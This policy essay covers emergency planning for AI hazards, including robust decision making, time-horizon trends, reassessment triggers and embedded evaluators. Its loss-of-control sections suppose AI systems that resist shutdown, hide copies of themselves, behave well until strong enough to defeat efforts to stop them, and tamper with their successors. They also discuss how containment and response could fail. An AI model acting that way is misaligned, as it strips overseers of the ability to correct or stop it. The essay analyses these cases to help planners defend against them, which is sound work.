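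Planners can then list the capabilities each scenario requires and look for those that recur. Laboratories that can quickly expand testing would help in all three scenarios, whereas ventilators would help mainly with the respiratory virus. The National Research Council thought it impractical to combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters into a single measure, but was more optimistic about comparing investments that reduce several risks at once. Planners can therefore recognise that backup power helps with both floods and cyberattacks without deciding which is worse.

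The invented state that prepared its hospitals for ransomware could make the same mistake as the UK. Attackers might quietly change patients' recorded drug doses for months instead of locking the files. The backups would then contain the wrong doses too, and the hospitals would need an independent record to check them against, perhaps from pharmacies. If the state can't tell which attack is coming, training nurses to run a ward on paper is a safer investment than the backups because it would help in both.

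### Options that hold up in many futures

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, turns this idea into a procedure. Analysts test every option in many different futures and look for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them. The usual approach is to forecast the most likely future and choose the best option for it.

Analysts begin by agreeing on the options and on what would count as failure. They then vary all the uncertain assumptions, often thousands of times on a computer, and record how each option performs. They look for the conditions that make the leading option fail, redesign it to cope with them, and test it again. Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, when they judge whether the remaining failures are plausible enough to worry about.

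As a small example with invented numbers, suppose a state can afford one of three programmes and considers three possible disasters. The main entries are losses averted, in billions of dollars. "Largest regret" is the most the state could lose by picking that programme instead of the best one for the disaster that happens.

| Programme | Ransomware in hospitals (60%) | Attack on power and water (20%) | Failure of a shared cloud provider (20%) | Expected | Worst result | Largest regret |
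|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital backups | 10 | 1 | 0 | **6.2** | 0 | 8 |
| Power and water security | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 9 |
| General recovery teams | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | **4** | **5** |

Hospital backups are best on average, but they achieve nothing if the cloud provider fails. The recovery teams never do as badly as either of the other options could. If the two less likely disasters are equally probable, backups have a higher expected value than the teams only when the chance of ransomware is above 44%. A planner who is sure that the chance is 60% should buy the backups, but one who regards that figure as a guess has good reason to prefer the teams.

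The redesign step can improve on both options. The first half of a budget often achieves more than half the benefit, so splitting the money between backups and teams might avert 8, 4 and 3. The expected value is 6.2, the same as for backups alone, but the worst result is 3 instead of zero.

A robust option avoids terrible results in every future tested, but it may not do very well in any of them. The choice of option also depends on which futures the analysts include. British planners could have tested dozens of options against their two disease scenarios and still missed the need for mass contact tracing.

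### How one think tank chose robust options for Europe

*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses a simpler approach based on judgement. It starts from five futures. AI progress slows in "Plateau", a few companies dominate in "Big AI", and the US and China compete in "Arms Race". Governments cooperate in "Diplomacy" after a serious incident or credible evidence of danger. AI systems automate their own improvement in "Takeoff".

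Evaluators rated more than 40 policies on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the five futures. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each policy and picked their top ten. CFG kept 20 policies that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw significant downside risks in particular futures. This is useful because an average would hide those risks.

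Six policies ranked as very urgent, including AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure, hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and unifying Europe's capital markets. The last shows that CFG was mainly asking what would strengthen Europe's strategic position, so its list isn't a ranking of defences against harm.

CFG also warns against picking single policies from the list, because they depend on one another. The advice is sensible, but this dependence makes the scores less reliable, because the evaluators rated each policy separately.

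More generally, favouring options that do well in every future tends to exclude insurance, such as a fire extinguisher, which is useless in most futures. A plan for shutting down a runaway AI agent might achieve nothing in "Plateau" and be vital in "Takeoff", and none of the 20 policies is such a plan. Comparing each option's largest regret would make such a plan more likely to be chosen, because lacking it in the one bad future could do so much harm.

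### Loss of control, the hardest case

Loss of control combines all these difficulties. It has no record of catastrophes, an AI system may react to attempts to stop it, and experts disagree about what loss of control would look like. Willis and colleagues listed ways to improve response and recovery for five of their six hazards, such as evacuations for asteroids and stockpiles of food and medical supplies for nuclear war. For AI, the sixth, they wrote "not applicable", given the uncertainty about pathways and outcomes.

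This accurately reflected how little anyone knew, but it didn't justify leaving the entry empty, because a hospital that has lost its computers needs much the same help whatever caused the failure. Willis and colleagues also recommend making plans once the evidence for a risk is adequate, and adapting planning where uncertainty can't be resolved. For loss of control, governments will have to rely on the second recommendation, because adequate evidence might not be available until the disaster has happened.

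A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), by another RAND team, did treat response as something to plan. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It reports no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain such a system, and containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. It recommends a shared definition, agreed procedures for escalating an incident, regular exercises, and quick, flexible containment measures.

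According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China already classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

"Loss of control" is easier to plan for when it is treated as a range of events rather than a single one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) places 12 scenarios on a scale of severity and persistence and divides them into three degrees. The mildest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are not severe or lasting. Planners can write ordinary capability targets for these events and some worse ones. The targets below are invented.

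| Task | Possible target | Can planners specify it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | Developer tells the government within an hour of finding an agent on computers it wasn't authorised to use | Yes |
| Decide | Officials with legal authority choose a response within four hours | Yes |
| Stop known copies | Cloud companies shut down every copy they can identify within two hours | Yes, for companies that cooperate |
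| Find hidden copies | Investigators find 90% of harmless test programs within a day | Partly; a real system might hide better |
| Keep services running | Hospitals and water utilities work for a week without the internet | Yes |
| Regain control of a system that is spreading worldwide and resisting | None | No; nobody has a method to time |

Five of the six tasks can have at least a provisional target, so "not applicable" was too pessimistic. The sixth has none, and it matters most in the worst case, because a country could meet every other target and still be unable to end the emergency.

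Decisions may be harder than the table suggests. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Jackson reports that in this series, uncertainty about who or what was responsible often kept participants from acting. Officials should therefore practise making decisions before they know whether they face a criminal group, a foreign government or a runaway system. Disconnecting an infected network is sensible in all three cases, but retaliating against a government could be a terrible mistake if a criminal group or a runaway system was responsible.

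There may also be no obvious moment from which to measure response time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A four-hour deadline is of little use without an agreed trigger. Governments could begin with a narrow one, such as an agent that keeps running for an hour after its operator has tried to stop it, and add others as they learn from incidents. The narrow trigger would miss a system that people keep obeying because it is useful.

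### Would any response work?

Many people doubt that any of this would help against a sufficiently capable system, because it could hide copies of itself, predict the response and wait until it was too strong to stop. The forum post *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* accepts that even the most luxurious bunker wouldn't help in the worst case, in which misaligned AI kills everyone. The AI Futures Project raised a similar objection to relying on ordinary controls.

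Research on drastic countermeasures partly supports the doubters. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to fight a rogue AI that has spread worldwide: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, iTiger's news summary of the study, reports that physically disconnecting the internet would mean cutting more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 submarine cables, which isn't feasible. Self-replicating programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power might lose to it, and an AI built to hunt it down would need so much autonomy that it could become a danger itself. The study found current tools ineffective against a global threat and prevention far more viable.

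One reply is that most incidents probably won't involve such a system. Early failures are likely to come from AI with uneven abilities that still depends on computers other people own. A fast shutdown could stop this kind of AI and reveal weaknesses before a more capable system exploits them. This reply is persuasive if weaker systems fail first and people notice. If a system behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat efforts to stop it, there may be no early failures to learn from.

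Others think society could be hardened even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a society able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also be protected against a rogue state or a company using an obedient one to seize power. Aligning the AI with its owner's wishes would not provide that protection. This added benefit is a good argument for research, but it is not evidence that hardening would succeed.

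Gruetzemacher's case for resilience still applies if response fails, because a hostile system would have fewer targets. But resilience of this kind wouldn't protect people from a system that could win by other means.

The objection is strongest as an argument about how to divide spending between response and prevention. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident that responders could handle is 1%, with a loss of $500 billion, and the chance of one they couldn't handle is 0.1%, with a loss of $10 trillion (far too low a figure if humanity doesn't survive). A response programme that averts 30% of the smaller loss and none of the larger one is worth $1.5 billion a year. Prevention that makes both kinds of incident 20% less likely is worth $3 billion a year. If the two cost the same, prevention should come first, but the response programme is still worth funding if it costs less than $1.5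 billion a year.

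## Keeping the assessment current when AI changes within months

American communities repeat the THIRA every three years and the SPR every year, but AI changes much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks they can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold between one SPR and the next, and roughly a thousandfold between one THIRA and the next.

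In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, the figure for public models was up to 27 hours. A state that finished its THIRA in March 2025 wasn't due to complete another until 2028.

### What the measure covers

METR calls this length a time horizon. To measure it, researchers time skilled professionals on each task, have the AI model attempt the same tasks, and plot how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which researchers predict the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works alone for 27 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

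Most of the tasks are less messy than ordinary work. They involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved at the pace METR reports, it would reach the estimated level 18 months later. Naam finds that the difference is growing, so the lag could be longer.

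The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even so, modest changes in the doubling time make a large difference over a few years. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over three years, the older figure implies roughly a hundredfold increase and the newer one about 330-fold. Planners shouldn't rely on the exact multiple, but a three-year-old scenario will be badly out of date under any of these estimates.

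A thousandfold longer horizon doesn't make AI a thousand times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Danger also depends on whether models can do particular harmful tasks. If breaking into a hospital's network takes a skilled person 40 hours, lengthening the horizon from one hour to four may change little, while doubling it from 27 hours to 54 could matter a great deal. Attackers also don't need a 50% success rate, because a group whose agents succeed 5% of the time can expect to get into ten hospitals by attacking 200.

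The horizon also leaves out how many people want to attack, what materials they need and how good the defences are. Planners can use the horizon to judge how quickly their scenarios are going out of date, but they need tests for each hazard to decide what the scenarios should contain.

### Four delays before a defence is ready

After a new AI capability appears, somebody has to notice it, planners have to update the hazard scenario, a legislature has to fund a defence, and engineers or officials have to build it. Different people control each step, so speeding up one doesn't speed up the others.

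Suppose a developer trains a model in January 2027 that could guide a novice through making an unfamiliar pathogen, and similar models become widely available in January 2028. The government wants a national network to detect such pathogens, but the network would take four years to build. The dates and delays are invented.

| Delay | Usual calendar | Done by | With every shortcut | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
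| Noticing the capability | 6 months | July 2027 | 1 month | February 2027 |
| Updating the scenario | 24 months, until the next THIRA | July 2029 | 1 month | March 2027 |
| Funding the network | 18 months | January 2031 | 6 months | September 2027 |
| Building the network | 48 months | **January 2035** | 48 months | **September 2031** |

On the usual schedule, the network is ready seven years after the models become widely available. The shortcuts cut that delay to three years and eight months. To have the network ready by January 2028, engineers would have had to start in January 2024, three years before the capability existed anywhere. If funding took six months, the government would have had to decide in July 2023.

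The decision on a defence like this has to be based on a forecast. The latest safe date to decide is the earliest plausible date of wide availability, minus the time needed for funding and building. A late network would still be useful against natural pandemics and later attacks, and the government can reduce the damage from delay by building in stages. If sites in the largest cities opened a year after funding, they would provide some cover from September 2028.

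Fast reassessment makes far more difference to defences that are quick to build. Suppose it takes six months to fund and carry out a rule that hospitals must keep offline backups, and the dangerous capability again becomes widely available in January 2028. On the usual calendar, the backups would be ready in January 2030, two years late. With faster noticing and updating, they would be ready in September 2027, four months early.

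### The time available for adaptation

In the framework Bernardi and colleagues proposed, diffusion follows development, and the interval between them gives society time to prepare. The interval usually ends gradually. A developer's staff use a model first, then the public gets access through a service with safeguards, and eventually people can run a similar model without safeguards.

There is little evidence on how long this takes. Meta's Llama leaked quickly, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a few months, so a planner should probably allow for months rather than years, which makes the 12 months in the example fairly generous.

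Cheaper training, leaks, theft, releases without safeguards and ways around safeguards all shorten the interval. AI-assisted research could shorten or lengthen it. If AI doubles the speed of every developer, work that would have taken followers six months takes three. If it mainly speeds up the leaders, followers may fall further behind. Developers can lengthen the interval by releasing a model in stages, but this helps only if defenders use the extra time.

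For loss of control, there may be no such interval. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to tamper with its successor. Planners who wait for a public launch would start too late for these cases.

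### Reassessing when test results change

A government could reopen a scenario whenever a model passes a test chosen in advance, instead of waiting for the next scheduled review. For the hospitals, a rule might require planners to review the ransomware scenario within 30 days if an AI agent breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network without human help.

The scheduled reviews should stay as a backstop, because test results can be late or missing. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, and METR warns that it sometimes skips models, so its results aren't a complete record of the most capable ones.

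A trigger is also hard to apply when the measurement is uncertain. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. That judgement was based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

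Most of the METR team put the speed-up at about two, but a figure of 1.3 or three wouldn't have surprised them. One benchmark-based estimate was 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration below two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two but called a higher figure plausible. Because these estimates are so close to the threshold, people can disagree in good faith about whether the company has crossed it, and the company has an interest in the answer.

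Governments can limit the cost of false alarms by setting a low threshold for cheap responses and a higher one for expensive responses. Suppose a test sets off ten alarms and only one is right. Each review costs $100,000, and the correct alarm lets a state finish a defence six months earlier, averting $20 million in losses. The ten reviews cost $1 million in total, so they are worth it. But if the state begins construction after every alarm and writes off $5 million on each of the nine false ones, it wastes $45 million to save $20 million. An independent body should decide whether a result has crossed either threshold.

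Frequent false alarms may also lead officials to take later reviews less seriously. Keeping the reviews short would help. Publishing how often past alarms led to a change would also help, because it would show which triggers almost never lead to one and therefore need a higher threshold.

Constant revision would also take staff time. FEMA expects each community to spend about 350 hours a year on its current reporting. If communities repeated the whole exercise every quarter and each round took as long, they would spend 1,400 hours a year, or about 70% of a full-time job. The yearly national cost would rise from $24 million to $96 million. It would be better to review only the scenarios that a test result affects.

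Revising a target can also hide progress. In the invented ransomware example, the state could restore 14 of 40 hospitals, leaving a gap of 65%. If a new scenario doubles the target to 80 hospitals, the gap rises to about 83% even though no hospital has become less prepared. The state should report its capability against both targets for at least a year, so that readers can tell whether the gap changed because of the hospitals or the scenario.

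### Preparing before the evidence arrives

Planners can also set provisional targets for responding to AI capabilities that don't exist yet. For example, a state could agree now on a target of 80 hospitals if AI agents become able to break into shared hospital software unaided. It would settle the arguments about scale, cost and responsibility before an emergency, and could start work when agents gain that ability.

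The biggest benefit comes from doing the slow, cheap work in advance. Suppose choosing sites, designing the equipment and getting permits take 18 of the 48 months needed for the pathogen network. A government that did this work now would have only 30 months of construction left. If the dangerous capability never appeared, the government would lose only what it had spent on preparation.

Provisional targets can lead planners to prepare for the wrong disaster, as Britain's influenza plan did. Targets should therefore specify a task, such as testing a million people a week for a new disease, rather than a particular pathogen. Measures that do well under robust decision making, such as general recovery teams, also need revising less often because they depend less on which forecast is right.

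Short exercises are useful whatever the forecast. Each month, the state could pick one hospital at random and give it a day to restore a copy of its patient records. Twelve results a year wouldn't measure the gap precisely, but they could reveal within weeks that a contract had lapsed or that a new kind of attack had defeated the backups. An annual exercise would find this much later.

Testing hospitals one at a time would not show whether a security firm shared by several of them could help them all at once, so the state should still hold one large exercise a year in which they all ask for help at the same time. Hospitals also need to know in advance how much staff time the monthly tests will take, because a drill can do harm if it disrupts patient care.

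### Using AI in the assessment

AI could do some of the work that makes frequent revision expensive. It can compare hundreds of emergency plans to find cases where two agencies each expect the other to act, or recalculate every gap after a target changes. People can check the results against the original documents fairly quickly.

AI is less reliable for deciding what to test. In METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a hospital drill is a different job, but it also requires judging what would be informative. For now, people should choose the scenarios and targets, although it would be sensible to repeat the comparison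 every six months because models are improving so quickly.

A list of every weakness in a state's hospitals would help attackers, so planners should keep it off AI services that aren't approved for sensitive data. For loss-of-control scenarios, they also shouldn't rely on a single model to assess the plans for shutting that model down.

### Who can see what is coming

Outsiders who watch only public releases can miss a change in the pace of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration.

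Developers gave outside evaluators much more access in late 2026. When METR assessed Anthropic, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed staff. Brinsa reports that METR didn't test the unreleased models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that Anthropic would give a METR team of six employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose findings may be more useful to a health department than a general measure of AI progress.

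In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The scope varies considerably:

| Evaluator | Company | What it can examine | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Speed of AI research: internal scores, training metrics, interviews | 12 August to 29 October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use | Four months |
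| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the company agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such explanations help readers tell whether an evaluator that reported no problem had been allowed to look for one.

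Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A pilot of six weeks or four months also gives only a brief view of companies whose models change throughout the year.

So far, governments can learn the evaluators' main conclusions but often not the reasons for them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

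When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to the committee's chair that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White also mentioned the company's work with the UK AI Security Institute, so ministers may know more than members of Parliament. That could lengthen the funding delay, because Parliament has to approve the money and may hesitate to pay for a defence against something it can't examine.

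Emergency planners need much less than the unredacted report. It would help them to know which hazard-related tests an internal model has passed, when staff began using it, and when the company expects to release it. A developer could give this information to a government body in confidence without revealing how it trained the model. The body would need a duty to use the results to update scenarios, perhaps through Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry, and to warn the agencies responsible for hospitals, laboratories and water. Receiving the results four months before release would leave enough time to change contracts, rehearse a shutdown or tell hospitals to check their backups, but far too little to build a detection network.
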